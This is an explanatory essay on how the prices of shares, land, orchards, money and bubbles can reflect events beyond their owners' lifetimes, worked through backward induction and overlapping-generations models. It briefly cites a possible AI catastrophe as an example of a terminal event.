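# Finite-lived investors and the pricing of events beyond their lifetimes

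## How a price can reflect events its owner will not live to see

Shares, land, houses and long-term bonds can produce income for decades, often after their current owners have died, retired or moved on. People may foresee a bad event long before it happens, such as a flood, a collapse in demand for some product, or a catastrophe that ends the whole financial system. The event could lower prices as soon as people learn of it if owners care about the price at which they will sell. If owners care only about the years in which they hold an asset, prices might not change until the event is close.

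A 75-year-old woman owns some shares and a cottage that she lets to tenants. She would be 94 in 2045, so an ordinary person might doubt that she has any reason to care about that year. They might also doubt that a fund manager does, if the manager's employer reviews the results every December.

Both have a short *horizon*, which is how far ahead an investor's own gains and losses reach. For the woman of 75 it is her lifetime, or somewhat longer if she plans to leave the cottage to her children. For many others it is a planned holding period. In an example from *Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)*, a chapter of an OpenStax finance textbook, Steve plans to keep a share for five years, collect $5 a year in dividends and then sell it for $25. To earn 10% a year he should pay $34.47, and $15.52 of that depends entirely on the selling price he expects.

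A professional investor's horizon may be the next performance review. Ma, Tang and Gomez (2018), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, collected the pay rules of more than 4,500 American funds for 2006 to 2011. At 79% of them, the manager's bonus depended explicitly on the fund's investment performance. The funds measured performance over periods ranging from one quarter to ten years, with an average of three years. A review every December therefore implies a shorter period than average, but even a ten-year period starting in 2026 would end nine years before 2045.

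### The one-sale identity

Someone who buys an asset and keeps it for a year gets two things from it, the year's income and the money from the sale. Both arrive later, so the buyer has to *discount* them, that is, work out what a future sum is worth today. At 5% a year, £105 next year is worth £100 now, because £100 would grow to £105 in the meantime. At the same rate, £100 at the end of 2045 is worth about £40 at the end of 2026. The price today is then

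P₀ = D₁ / (1 + r) + P₁ / (1 + r)

where P₀ is today's price, D₁ is next year's income, P₁ is the price a year from now and r is the yearly rate of return.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis derives this relation from the accounting definition of a return. It holds for the actual income, return and sale price, whatever investors believe. It describes behaviour when a buyer applies it in advance, using the income she expects, the return she requires and the asset's *resale value*, the price she expects to sell it for. If she expects to sell a share for £102 next year, its resale value to her is £102, even if it later sells for £80.

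Next year's buyer faces the same sum, so P₁ = (D₂ + P₂) / (1 + r). Putting this in place of P₁ gives

P₀ = D₁ / (1 + r) + D₂ / (1 + r)² + P₂ / (1 + r)²

and treating P₂ in the same way gives

P₀ = D₁ / (1 + r) + D₂ / (1 + r)² + D₃ / (1 + r)³ + P₃ / (1 + r)³

The first owner sells after one year and never collects D₂ or D₃, but both affect what she will pay because they affect what she can sell for. In *How To Value a Stock*, a public lecture, Edmans (2022) repeats the substitution indefinitely for an owner who sells after two years. That owner receives the first two dividends explicitly, in his terms, and all the later ones implicitly, through the selling price. The result is the asset's *fundamental value*, the discounted sum of all the income it will ever pay. For a flat, Edmans explains, that income is the future rents. The idea goes back to the security analyst John Burr Williams, who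 summed it up in a verse, quoted by the CFA Institute, saying that people keep a cow for her milk, a hen for her eggs and a stock "for her dividends".

The dividends a short-term owner collects can be a tiny part of a share's value. Edmans uses Tesco, the British supermarket chain, as an example. Tesco has just paid a dividend of 3p a share, and its investors require a return of 3% a year. If the dividend grows by 2% a year forever, the share is worth 306p. If it grows by 2% for two years and by 1.5% after that, the share is worth 205p. An investor who plans to sell after two years collects the same two dividends either way, 3.06p and 3.12p, so her entire loss of about 100p comes from the lower resale price. This is an extreme case because the discount rate is low, and at a higher rate distant dividends would contribute less to the price.

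The same arithmetic works for an event with a known date. Suppose a cottage earns £5,000 a year after costs, for ever, and buyers require a 5% return, so it is worth £100,000. At the end of 2026, everybody learns that a flood at the end of 2045 will cost whoever then owns the cottage £40,000 in repairs, after which the rent will continue as before.

| Sale at the end of | Price without the flood | Price if every buyer allows for the flood |
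|---|---|---|
| 2026 | £100,000 | £84,200 |
| 2036 | £100,000 | £74,200 |
| 2044 | £100,000 | £61,900 |

The figures in the right-hand column come from *backward induction*, which economists use to work out today's price by starting from the last sale and stepping back one sale at a time. A year after buying, the buyer at the end of 2044 will have £5,000 in rent, a £40,000 bill and a cottage worth £100,000. That leaves her with £65,000, so she will pay £61,900 for the cottage. The buyer at the end of 2043 expects to sell to her at that price and so pays £63,700, and so on back to 2026.

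The whole loss falls on the woman who owns the cottage when the news comes out, although she will be dead by 2045. Someone who buys it from her for £84,200 and sells it ten years later for £74,200 still earns 5% a year, because the rents are high relative to the purchase price. The price falls by much less than the repair bill because the bill is discounted. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the bill would lower the 2026 price by only £9,300, and at 2% it would lower it by £27,500. A small drop in price is therefore weak evidence that investors have ignored a distant event.

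### What each buyer must expect of the next

Each step of the calculation depends on what one owner expects of the next. The buyer in 2036 has to expect that the next buyer will allow for the flood, and will expect the buyer after that to do the same. Suppose instead that the woman of 75 is certain of the flood but believes that whoever buys the cottage in 2036 will know nothing about it. She then expects to sell for £100,000, so the cottage is worth £100,000 to her today, the same as if she did not know about the flood.

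The assumption that each buyer expects the next to reason the same way is safest when the event is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on without end. A flood map becomes common knowledge when the mayor presents it to a meeting of the whole village. If the council instead sends the map to each house, each household may read it and still wonder whether the neighbours did.

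Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, worked out what can happen when buyers hold different information. They used an *overlapping generations model*, in which traders live for a few periods, buy assets when young, sell them to younger traders when old, spend the money and die. They gave traders short lives to bring out a concern with near-term prices, which they point out longer-lived traders can share. If everyone has the same information, today's price reflects distant payoffs much as the cottage's price does, but this generally fails to hold if each trader also has private information.

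Prices can differ from traders' average estimate of what an asset is worth because traders also have to guess each other's estimates. A trader with one public clue and one private clue of equal quality gives them equal weight when she estimates what the asset will pay. When she estimates what other traders think it will pay, she gives the public clue more weight because she knows they have all seen it. In the simplest case, where nobody learns anything more over time, the private clues have a weight of one half in the average estimate, a quarter in the average estimate of that average, and an eighth one step further on. The gap between prices and the average estimate remains in the full model, where traders also learn from past prices.

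If owners hold an asset for three years each, it will be sold about six times between 2026 and an event in 2045. If they hold it for one year each, it will be sold nearly twenty times. Over these sales, the price could stop reflecting a danger that many people privately suspect but no public source confirms, even if every trader behaves sensibly.

Even if all buyers agree, the substitution has another gap, because it never removes the resale price from the equation and only pushes it further into the future. Usually the discounted resale price then shrinks towards zero. But if investors expect the price to rise for ever at the discount rate, it does not shrink, as the textbook chapter *Derivation of the DDM* explains, and an extra condition is needed to rule this out. For example, a token that pays no income has a fundamental value of zero, but it can sell for £100 today if each owner expects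 the next to pay 5% more, since each then earns the required 5%. Economists call this a *rational bubble*, a price above fundamental value that buyers with correct expectations accept because they expect to resell.

### Two answers to the question

On one view, investors' short horizons can keep a distant event from affecting prices. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the classic statement of this view in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He wrote that professional investors care less about what an asset is worth to someone who keeps it than about what the market will pay for it "three months or a year hence". He did not think this foolish, because it makes no sense for an investor to pay 25 now for a share she believes is worth 30 if she expects the market to value it at 20 in three months. Keynes compared this kind of investing to Old Maid, a card game in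 which the players know that one bad card is going round and each tries to pass it on before the end.

He also doubted that people had much long-range knowledge for a price to reflect. He thought they knew little, and sometimes nothing, about what a railway or a copper mine would yield ten years ahead, and that those who seriously tried to estimate it were often too few to govern the market. He added that life "is not long enough" for such estimates, and that investors who attempted them had to work harder, needed larger reserves to ride out falls in the price, and could expect little mercy from the committees that employed them if their early results were poor.

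The opposing view is that a distant event can affect today's price because investors expect to resell. Against a common criticism of the stock market, Edmans argues that even people who hold shares for less than a year must care about what happens to a company afterwards, because its long-term prospects affect the price at which they will sell. If the price does not reflect a danger, a professional trader who sees it can also profit by *short selling*, which means selling a borrowed asset to gain if its price falls. Someone who borrows a share, sells it for £100 and buys it back later for £84 keeps £16, less the cost of borrowing. Such sales help push the price down.

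Keynes and Edmans both accept the one-sale identity, and both describe an owner who looks to the selling price. They differ over what determines that price a few months or years from now. For Edmans it is the income still to come, and for Keynes it is largely the mood of other traders. Which of them is nearer the truth in a given market depends on whether enough buyers with a long view will be there when today's owner sells, and on the extent to which well-informed traders can act on what they know. Economists call the costs, risks and deadlines that stop such traders from correcting a wrong price *limits to arbitrage*. A short seller who is right about 2045 may still have to return the share in 2028, at a loss, if its price has risen in the meantime. A cottage is hard to sell short at all, because nobody can easily borrow one to sell.

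### Events that spare the owners and events that do not

The flood is a *survivable* event. It damages the cottage, but there are still tenants, buyers and banks afterwards, and the woman who sold in 2036 can spend the proceeds in 2050 if she lives that long. An event can be survivable even if it wipes out the asset altogether. A *terminal* event leaves nobody to collect or spend the money. An AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a loss of control to AI so complete that financial claims become worthless to their holders, is terminal.

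Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who write on economics and AI, similarly distinguish disasters that devastate property from those that exterminate humanity. They argue that people who fear a survivable disaster may save more as a precaution, which tends to lower the *real interest rate*, the interest rate minus inflation. People who expect extinction have no reason to save for the years after it, so they have less to lend and the real rate should rise. Chow and colleagues also expect the real rate to rise if people foresee that AI will make them much richer, but that separate claim need not hold in the model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

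The owner of the cottage can escape the flood by selling and putting the money into something on higher ground. Nobody can escape extinction by swapping shares for bonds or cash, so selling helps only those who spend the proceeds beforehand. A woman of 75 with no heirs may have had no plans for the money in 2045, in which case the catastrophe can affect her only through the price that younger buyers, who did have such plans, will pay for her assets. Short sellers profit only if the price falls while there is still a market in which to buy the asset back, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden enough catastrophe would give the market no chance to correct itself. A trader who foresees the event can therefore make money only if other people come to fear it well before it happens.

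In most of the cases, the asset loses its value or comes to an end while the people who trade it carry on. The cases cover an orchard with a known last harvest; money and gold; fund managers who must sell before the news comes out; industry shares; demand that was predictable from birth records; Chinese warrants (tradable rights to buy or sell shares up to a set date) and laboratory shares with a known last day; coastal homes exposed to rising seas; savers of different ages who face a catastrophe in 2035 or 2045; and the bond and share markets of 2026, facing a possible AI catastrophe in the 2030s or 2040s.

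## An orchard passed between generations until a known last harvest

An imaginary orchard with a known last harvest shows how early a distant event can affect the price of an asset that pays a regular income. Each owner keeps the trees for a while, sells them to someone younger and leaves nothing to heirs, so nobody cares about the last harvest for its own sake. In one version, the villagers can always earn 5% a year elsewhere. In the other, the village is cut off and its people can save only by buying the orchard or storing grain. All the prices are calculated from these assumptions.

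### When savers can earn 5% elsewhere

The orchard yields £100 a year after costs. If the trees were going to bear fruit for ever, the orchard would be worth £2,000, because £2,000 in a bank at 5% would also pay £100 a year. Then the whole village learns that a disease in the soil will kill the trees straight after the harvest 20 years from now. The land will be useless afterwards, but the village and the bank will continue.

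Suppose that each owner keeps the orchard for five years. The person who buys it in year 15 will collect five harvests and then have nothing to sell, so she will pay only what the harvests are worth, £433. The person who buys it in year 10 also collects five harvests worth £433, and then sells the orchard for £433. Because that sale is five years away, it is worth £339 when he buys, so he will pay £772. The same calculation gives the two earlier prices.

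| Year of purchase | Harvests left | Value of the buyer's own five harvests | Value, at purchase, of the resale price | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | £433 | £0 | £433 |
| 10 | 10 | £433 | £339 | £772 |
| 5 | 15 | £433 | £605 | £1,038 |
| Today | 20 | £433 | £813 | £1,246 |

Today's price falls 38%, from £2,000 to £1,246, even though today's buyer will sell the orchard 15 years before the last harvest. Almost two thirds of what she pays is for its resale value. As with the flooded cottage, the buyer still earns 5% a year, and the loss falls on whoever owns the orchard when the news comes out.

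As long as every buyer expects the next to calculate the price in the same way, the price does not depend on how long each owner keeps the orchard. It is £1,246 today whether 20 people own the orchard for one year each or one person owns it for all 20 years, because either way the price is the value of the same 20 harvests.

A quicker way to find the loss is to value the harvests the disease removes, which are all those after year 20. An everlasting orchard bought in year 20 would cost £2,000, which is worth £754 today. The loss is therefore 1/1.05²⁰, or 38%, of the price without the disease. It shrinks as the last harvest gets further away, but never reaches zero. For a last harvest 40 years away it is 14%, for one 60 years away 5%, and for one 100 years away less than 1%.

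An uncertain loss lowers the price by less. If everyone thinks there is a 10% chance that the disease will kill the trees in year 20, and buyers care only about the average result, the price falls by a tenth of £754, or about £75 (3.8%). If the villagers learn nothing more, the discount grows by 5% a year and reaches £200 just after the twentieth harvest. The price then jumps to £2,000 if the trees are healthy and drops to zero if they are not.

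The example assumes that the bank's rate stays at 5% whatever happens to the orchard. This is reasonable for a village or country too small to affect world interest rates. Economists call such a country a small open economy. Rezai and van der Ploeg use one in *The Politics of Carbon Pricing* to study a charge on carbon emissions. The charge lowers wages, but financial assets still earn the world interest rate.

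### Why growing income puts more of the value far away

The orchard's income stays the same every year, but the dividends on shares usually grow. Suppose that next year's income is D₁, that income grows at a rate g each year, and that buyers require a return r, which is higher than g. The price today is then

P₀ = D₁ / (r − g)

In year T, income will be (1 + g)ᵀ times as high, and so will the price. To find what that later price is worth today, divide it by (1 + r)ᵀ. The later price covers all the income after year T and nothing before it, so

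share of today's value lying beyond year T = ((1 + g) / (1 + r))ᵀ

For the orchard, where g is zero and r is 5%, the formula gives the same 38% for 20 years. For shares with a required return of 7% and dividends growing at 5%, it gives about 69%.

| Years ahead | Orchard (r = 5%, g = 0) | Shares (r = 7%, g = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 91% |
| 10 | 61% | 83% |
| 20 | 38% | 69% |
| 40 | 14% | 47% |

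The figure is as high as 69% because the required return is only two percentage points above the growth rate. A dividend that is £1 today will have grown to £2.65 in 20 years, which is worth 69p today at a required return of 7% a year. People may find this surprising because they think of the discount rate alone. Without growth, £1 due in 20 years would be worth only 26p today, and the years after that would seem hardly to matter.

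This gap equals the dividend yield, which is next year's dividend divided by the price. A low yield therefore suggests that most of the price depends on the distant future. In Edmans's example of Tesco, the gap was one percentage point, and about 98% of the share's value lay beyond the second dividend. If there is a 10% chance that all dividends will stop after 20 years, shares with a gap of two points should lose about 6.9% of their value, nearly twice as much as the orchard. A bond that makes its last payment in ten years should lose nothing.

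The 69% depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If dividends grew by 3% a year instead of 5%, 47% of the value would come from dividends paid after 20 years. Few companies could grow by 5% a year for ever, and many will close or be taken over, so the formula fits a whole share market better than a single company.

### When the village is cut off

The second version has no bank. People live for two periods of, say, 30 years each. The young earn a wage of 100 sacks of grain, and the old earn nothing and live on their savings. The population is constant, with one old person for every young one.

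The young have *log utility*, which means that the satisfaction they get from eating c sacks is the logarithm of c. Someone who saves s sacks, and gets back R sacks in old age for each one saved, chooses s to make this as large as possible:

log(100 − s) + log(R × s)

The second term equals log R + log s, so R does not affect the best choice of s, which is always 50. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but a person also needs to save less to eat well in old age. With log utility, these two effects exactly cancel. Diamond derives the same result in *National Debt in a Neoclassical Growth Model* (1965), in an example where people work in youth and retire in old age.

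The young can spend their 50 sacks on the orchard or put them into a grain store, which gives back what they put in. The orchard yields 10 sacks per generation. A young person buys it, collects the harvest in old age and then sells the trees to the next generation. Assume that nobody will pay for dead trees, although people sometimes pay for things that yield nothing, such as money.

Let Pₙ be the price when there are n harvests left. A buyer who pays Pₙ will get back 10 sacks plus the next price, Pₙ₋₁. If people put some grain in the store and spend the rest on the orchard, both must give the same return, so the buyer must get back exactly what she paid:

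Pₙ = 10 + Pₙ₋₁

With one harvest left the price is 10, with two it is 20, and so on. But the young have only 50 sacks to spend, and the price cannot go above that. Therefore

Pₙ = the smaller of 50 and 10 × n

| Harvests left | Price with a store | Buyers' return per generation | Price with no store | Buyers' return per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 20% | 50 | 20% |
| 6 | 50 | 20% | 50 | 20% |
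| 5 | 50 | 0% | 50 | 20% |
| 3 | 30 | 0% | 50 | 20% |
| 2 | 20 | 0% | 50 | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 50 | −80% |

The price would also be 50 sacks if the trees lasted forever, so news that the last harvest is more than five generations away does not change it. Every villager knows and believes the date, but the price depends on how much the young need to save. The orchard returns 60 sacks for 50, which makes it a better investment than the store, and the young would buy more of it if they had not already put all their savings into it.

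If the news arrives when only three harvests are left, the price drops at once from 50 to 30, and the old people about to sell take the loss. The turning point of five generations is the savings of the young divided by the harvest. If the harvest were 25 sacks, it would be two generations, or about 60 years.

The orchard's price is 50 with six harvests left, the same as with everlasting trees, because lower interest rates in later generations exactly make up for the missing harvests. The price equals the orchard's fundamental value in both cases. With everlasting trees, savers earn 20% per generation forever, and a harvest of 10 each generation, discounted at 20%, is worth 50. With six harvests left, savers earn 20% for one generation and 0% after that, so the remaining harvests, which total 60, are worth 50 after one generation's discount.

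Interest rates could not be this low if the orchard lasted for ever. If the rate were always zero, endless harvests of 10 sacks would have unlimited value and nobody could afford the orchard. Economists have known the general form of this result since a 1987 paper by McCallum, and Hirano and Toda (2026) describe it in *Land, G versus R, and Infinite Debt Rollover*. In an economy with overlapping generations and land, where everything grows at the same pace, the interest rate is higher than the growth rate. The cut-off village does not grow, and its interest rate with everlasting trees is 20% per generation.

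### When there is nothing else to buy

Now suppose that rats get into the grain store, so that the orchard is the only way to save. The young must spend 50 sacks on it whatever it returns, or they will have nothing to eat in old age. The price stays at 50 until the last sale, when the buyers pay 50 sacks for a single harvest of 10, knowing that they will lose 80% of their savings. Earlier generations all earn their usual 20%, so the whole loss falls on the last buyers.

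The people who come after them are worse off still, as they have no way to save. Their position resembles the economy in Samuelson (1958), *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, which made overlapping generations a standard tool. Diamond describes it as a world without durable goods, in which interest rates depend on loans between people of different ages. *Overlapping Generations*, an essay for the model's fiftieth anniversary, explains that the model surprised economists because even undisturbed competitive markets can produce a wasteful result, meaning that a different arrangement would make some people better off and nobody worse off. In the village without trees, for example, everyone could eat in old age if each generation of young people fed the old. Wallace (1977), in *Samuelson's Pure Consumption Loans Model With Constant Returns-to-Scale Storage*, studied the model with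 storage added.

Finite lives alone therefore do not prevent a known last harvest from affecting the orchard's price. Owners are mortal and selfish in all three villages, yet in the village with a bank, news of a last harvest 20 years away lowers the price by 38%. In the village with a grain store, news of a last harvest lowers the price only if the date is less than five generations away, and in the village with neither, it never does. How far in advance the price responds depends on what else savers can buy.

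The return on the alternative matters as well as its existence. Suppose the store gave back 25% more grain than people put in. An everlasting orchard would then be worth 40 sacks, and the young would always have 10 left over for the store. A last harvest at any distance would lower the price, and one ten generations away would lower it by 11%. The dividing line in this example is a return of 20% per generation, or only about 0.6% a year over 30 years. Most savers today can earn more than that, at least at the long-run returns assumed in the share example.

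The village with a bank is therefore a good description of a single orchard, or a single company's shares, whose owners can easily buy something else. The cut-off village is closer to the position of all the world's savers, who cannot invest outside the world. Unlike the villagers, though, these savers can build new things. In Diamond's model they save by lending to entrepreneurs, who use the money for machinery and other capital. Capital in that model is the same good as food and can be eaten at any time, so its price cannot fall as a last date approaches.

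### Share prices and the number of savers

*Demography and the Long-Run Predictability of the Stock Market* (Geanakoplos, Magill and Quinzii, 2004) presents a larger model of the cut-off village and compares it with American share prices. People in the model are young, middle-aged and retired for 20 years each, and the middle-aged do most of the saving. The only lasting asset is land or trees that pay the same income every period. Generations alternate between 79 million people, the number of Americans born in the post-war baby boom, and 52 million, the number born from 1925 to 1944.

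When the large generation reaches middle age and starts saving for retirement, the price of the asset rises about 130%, from 52 to 120, although total income is only 7% higher. The real interest rate is 6.4% a year when the price is low and about to rise, and −0.3% when it is high and about to fall. As in the cut-off village, the price depends mainly on how much people need to save.

Everyone in the model can see these changes coming, since the people who will be middle-aged in 20 years are already young adults. Geanakoplos and colleagues found that this foresight makes the price of land vary more, whereas the economist James Poterba had argued that rational investors would buy early and smooth out the effect. If people put whatever they have left in middle age into land without looking ahead, the price varies by about 50%. When they do look ahead, members of the large generation realise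 that they will have to sell to a small one at a poor price, so they save more for retirement, which pushes today's price up further.

A low expected resale price can thus raise today's price if savers have no other way to save and badly want a steady income. This also happens in the village with neither bank nor store if its people dislike uneven consumption as strongly as those in the model of Geanakoplos and colleagues. If they give youth and old age equal weight, the last buyers would pay about 83 sacks for their one harvest, whereas everlasting trees would cost about 46.

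The effect is much weaker when people can build new capital instead of bidding up the price of old land. If they can add to capital freely, the price varies by 40% instead of 130%. When it is costly to change the amount of capital quickly, the result moves back towards the land model's. The effect of a large cohort of savers on prices, like that of a distant last harvest, depends a lot on what else people can buy.

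The evidence from actual markets is mixed. Between 1945 and 2002, American share prices relative to company earnings rose and fell with the ratio of middle-aged people to young adults, which accounted for 55% of the variation. But the period included only three long waves, as the researchers point out, and real interest rates moved less than the model predicted. In Japan, share prices turned at almost exactly the same time as the population ratio, but in Germany there was little sign of a link. The researchers treated the United States as a closed economy because foreigners held less than 4% of American shares up to 1975. They warned that this was changing, and that American prices might come to depend on the ages of savers in other countries too.

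### Owners with a stake in years they will not see

If the resale price reflects distant income, selfish owners have a reason to protect that income. Karp and Rezai (2012), in *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy with Overlapping Generations*, apply this to a tax that protects a natural resource. The people in their model live for two periods and care only about themselves. The old own the fixed stock of capital and sell it to the young. The tax lowers everyone's real income at first, but the resource recovers and capital becomes more productive later. The price of capital is the discounted sum of all its future profits, so it rises immediately. The old gain more from the higher price than they lose in current income, although they will die before the resource has recovered.

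The young do not gain in the same way, because wages depend only on what labour produces now, while the price of capital depends on what it will produce later. In most cases that matter for the environment, the tax would make the young worse off over their whole lives. The old can win their agreement by giving them a larger share of the tax revenue.

Karp and Rezai assume that people are equally happy to consume early or late as long as they get a fixed reward for waiting. Like the bank in the village, this keeps the return that savers require constant, so the full effect of the news shows up in the price. Karp, Peri and Rezai (2021) relax this assumption in *Asset prices and incentives for climate policy*. They also let people produce new capital, at a cost that rises as they produce more, and work out prices backwards from a last period in which capital sells for nothing.

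With log utility, the asset price no longer gives the old owners an incentive to protect the climate. The young save the same share of their income whatever the future return, as in the cut-off village, so a better future climate does not make them bid more for capital. The policy still costs something today, which reduces their income and lowers the price. The price can rise if people are more willing to postpone consumption when returns improve than log utility implies. Climate economists usually assume that people are less willing, in which case the policy lowers the price of capital and the old owners lose.

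Estimates of how much this stake matters have become more modest. *Asset Prices and Climate Policy* (Karp and Rezai, 2018) concluded that asset markets could lead selfish people to cut emissions significantly. *Selfish Incentives for Climate Policy* (Karp, Peri and Rezai, 2024) instead emphasised the young, who will live to feel more of the warming themselves. Peri told the University of Colorado (2025) that the effect through the wealth of asset owners was "quantitatively small".

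The form a future cost takes also affects whether it reaches today's owners. *How to Protect Future Generations Using Tax Base Restrictions* (Rangel, 2002) models a selfish generation that owns all the land, decides how much public debt to leave, and then sells the land to its successors. If the successors must repay the debt through a land tax, each extra £1 of debt lowers the value of the land by £1, because buyers subtract the tax from what they will pay. The present owners therefore gain nothing by borrowing. If the successors repay through income tax instead, they cut their spending on land by only part of what they lose to the tax. If they would spend 30p of each extra £1 on land, its value falls by only 30p for each £1 of debt.

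In Rangel's model, if the present generation leaves its successors something valuable that does not reduce their taxes, the price of land does not change, because everyone receives the benefit whether or not they pay more for land. Owners therefore have a stake in the future only where it changes what buyers will pay. In the published version, Rangel (2005) adds that the full reform could not win a vote because it would hurt the present generation, but that a weaker rule covering only public investments and not the debt could benefit everyone.

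These models assume that buyers work out future costs correctly. Karp, Peri and Rezai cite evidence that American land prices do incorporate climate forecasts. But Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024) studied a simpler and more certain cost, the Danish land tax, and found no effect on home prices. Tax rates were public and differed between municipalities for years at a time, so buyers should have paid less for homes where the tax was higher. The estimates were precise enough to rule out the possibility that prices reflected the whole future tax. The researchers concluded that current owners share the burden with tenants and later buyers. Higher rents could explain part of the result, because they would compensate owners for the tax. To the extent that later buyers bear the rest, sellers have avoided that part of the tax.

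## Money and gold, which are worth only what the next buyer will give

In the village with neither trees nor a grain store, the young have no way to save. Suppose the young still earn 100 sacks of grain each, and each old person now has a garden that yields 10. People therefore eat 100 sacks in youth and 10 in old age, although they would prefer to eat more evenly. One day the old print a fixed number of notes, promise nothing in return for them, and offer them to the young for grain.

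If the young expect the next generation to accept the notes at the same price, they can save by buying them. Someone with log utility who pays s sacks for notes, and later gets s sacks back, chooses s to make this as large as possible:

log(100 − s) + log(10 + s)

The best choice is 45, which lets everyone eat 55 sacks in youth and 55 in old age. The notes pay no income, so their fundamental value is zero, but they sell for 45 sacks in every generation. This is how money works in Samuelson's model, and it is the standard example of a rational bubble. The notes could also be worth nothing. If the young expect the next generation to refuse the notes, the young will refuse them too, and their expectation will also prove correct.

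The notes keep their value only because there is always another generation to take them. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, argued that price bubbles disappear if traders plan properly for the whole future. If a fixed group trades forever, its members cannot all plan to sell out at a profit, because somebody has to end up holding the notes. In the village, each holder sells to a newcomer and then dies, so short lives make this kind of bubble possible as long as the line of newcomers never ends.

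### How fast a bubble can grow

If savers can earn interest elsewhere, the price of the notes has to rise at the interest rate. But the young can buy notes only with their savings, which grow no faster than the economy. *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* (Tirole, 1985) showed that a bubble can therefore last only if the interest rate without it would be below the economy's growth rate.

Suppose a village has a bank that pays 5% a year, and the villagers' savings total £50,000 and do not grow. If the notes are worth £1,000 today, they must be worth £52,000 in 81 years to match the bank's return, which is more than everybody's savings. Nobody will buy them in year 80 at the price the previous owner needs, so nobody will buy them in year 79 either, and so on back to today. If the notes start at £1 in total, their required value exceeds the savings after 222 years. The limit on savings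 thus rules out the bubble even without a fixed last date.

When the interest rate is below the growth rate, Tirole found that a bubble can have any size up to a maximum. The largest bubble grows in step with the economy and raises the interest rate to the growth rate. Smaller ones grow more slowly than the economy and eventually become a negligible part of it. He thought the largest bubble would leave people better off, because an economy with such low interest rates has too much capital. *Asset Bubbles and Endogenous Growth* instead models an economy whose growth rate depends on how much people invest. In that economy, a bubble slows growth and harms every generation born after it appears.

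Very few things become bubbles. Tirole wrote that he could price one of his childhood drawings at $1,000 but doubted that he could convince anyone to invest in it. He thought that a bubble needs a durable, scarce asset and a shared belief that it has value. Gold, diamonds and rare stamps are all durable and scarce.

Land whose rents grow as fast as the rest of the economy makes a bubble impossible. It keeps the interest rate above the growth rate, as in the cut-off village with everlasting trees, and a bubble cannot last at such a high rate. Using a much more general model, *Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles* (Santos and Woodford, 1997) showed that bubbles cannot exist if the income from assets is more than a negligible part of the economy's total income. It concluded that the conditions for bubbles, including those in some well-known models of money, are "relatively fragile".

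Tirole had noticed one way round this obstacle. Much of the future income from assets will come from assets that do not exist yet and that nobody can sell in advance. His examples are a painting by a master of the next century and a patent on a future invention. If new assets keep appearing, a bubble can exist even when the income from all assets grows as fast as the economy.

### When a bubble has to form

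*Bubble Necessity Theorem* (Hirano and Toda, 2023) shows that a bubble must exist if an asset's income grows more slowly than the economy but faster than the interest rate that would apply if the asset did not exist.

For example, suppose a country's income grows by 3% a year and its land rents by 1%, and people are so keen to save that the interest rate would be 0% if they could not buy land. If land were worth only its future rents, its price would also grow by 1% a year and would eventually be tiny compared with people's savings. The interest rate would then fall back towards 0%, but at 0%, rents that grow for ever have an infinite value, so the land's price could not be tiny. The only consistent outcome is that land costs more than the value of its rents and its price keeps up with the economy. Hirano and Toda suggest that this can happen when productivity grows faster in services and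 other industries that need little land than in farming or property.

In the village where the orchard is the only way to save, the young always spend 50 sacks on it, so no other price is possible. If the trees last for ever but the harvest halves each generation, from 10 sacks to 5 and then 2.5, successive generations of buyers earn 20%, 10% and then 5%. Discounted at these returns, all the harvests are worth 15.7 sacks, and the other 34.3 sacks of the price are a bubble.

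In this example, the harvests account for 31% of the price at first, 18% a generation later and 9% after that. Bosi, Le Van and Pham (2025), in *To Bubble or Not to Bubble*, proved that whenever an asset with income has a bubble, its fundamental value shrinks towards zero as a share of its price. They also proved that when people's other income is the same in every generation, a bubble can exist if and only if two conditions hold. The interest rate without the asset must be below the growth rate of the population, and the asset's income per head, added up over all generations, must be finite. The halving harvests add up to 20 sacks, so they meet the second condition. A steady harvest of 10 sacks has no finite total, which is why the ordinary orchard had no bubble.

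Tirole claimed in 1985 that a bubble must form if an asset pays a steady income and the interest rate would be negative without one. Pham and Toda (2025), in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'*, found an economy that meets his conditions but has no bubble. It starts with so little capital that buying the asset uses up the savings needed to build more, and capital dwindles to nothing. They proved that the claim holds if the economy starts with enough capital and the asset's income is small enough. Tirole's better-known result about assets that pay nothing still holds.

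### A last date that everyone knows

Suppose people trade the village notes once a year, at the end of the year, and in 2026 the mayor tells a meeting of the whole village that the notes will be void from the end of 2045. Someone who buys notes at the end of 2044 can never sell them, so she will give no grain for them. The buyer at the end of 2043 knows this and gives nothing either. The same is true of every earlier buyer, so the notes become worthless on the day of the announcement.

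The result is the same if the notes will be void in 2145. For an orchard, a last harvest 100 years away lowered the price by less than 1%, because each buyer still collected harvests in the meantime. The notes produce no income, so their price is entirely resale value, and a final resale value of zero makes every earlier one zero too, even if the villagers have no other way to save. They would pay 50 sacks for an orchard with one harvest left because they would get that harvest, but the last buyer of the notes would get nothing back.

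The argument depends on common knowledge of the date. Suppose instead that the council writes to each household. Everyone reads the letter, but each villager thinks there is a 10% chance that the next person she trades with has not read it and would still pay the usual price of £100. Assume that savings earn no interest. The notes are then worth £100 to her times the chance that at least one buyer before 2045 has not read the letter. In 2026, with 18 possible sales to come, that chance is 85%, so she will pay £85. The price falls to £61 by 2035, £34 by 2040 and £10 by 2043, and reaches zero only in 2044.

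Everyone in this village knows the date. The price stays high because people are wrong about what the others know, so this is *hot-potato trading* rather than a rational bubble. In hot-potato trading, people buy an asset they think is overpriced in order to sell it to someone else before the price falls. Disagreement about an asset's value can also keep its price too high if pessimists find it hard to sell short.

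Dong, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Who Keeps a Bubble Alive?*, apply the same backward reasoning to crypto tokens that people buy only to resell. In their model, an organisation pays to keep the token's market running, but has a reason to do so only while it holds enough tokens. If investors learn that it will hold too few after a certain date, the token will be worthless after that date, and the price collapses as soon as the news is common knowledge.

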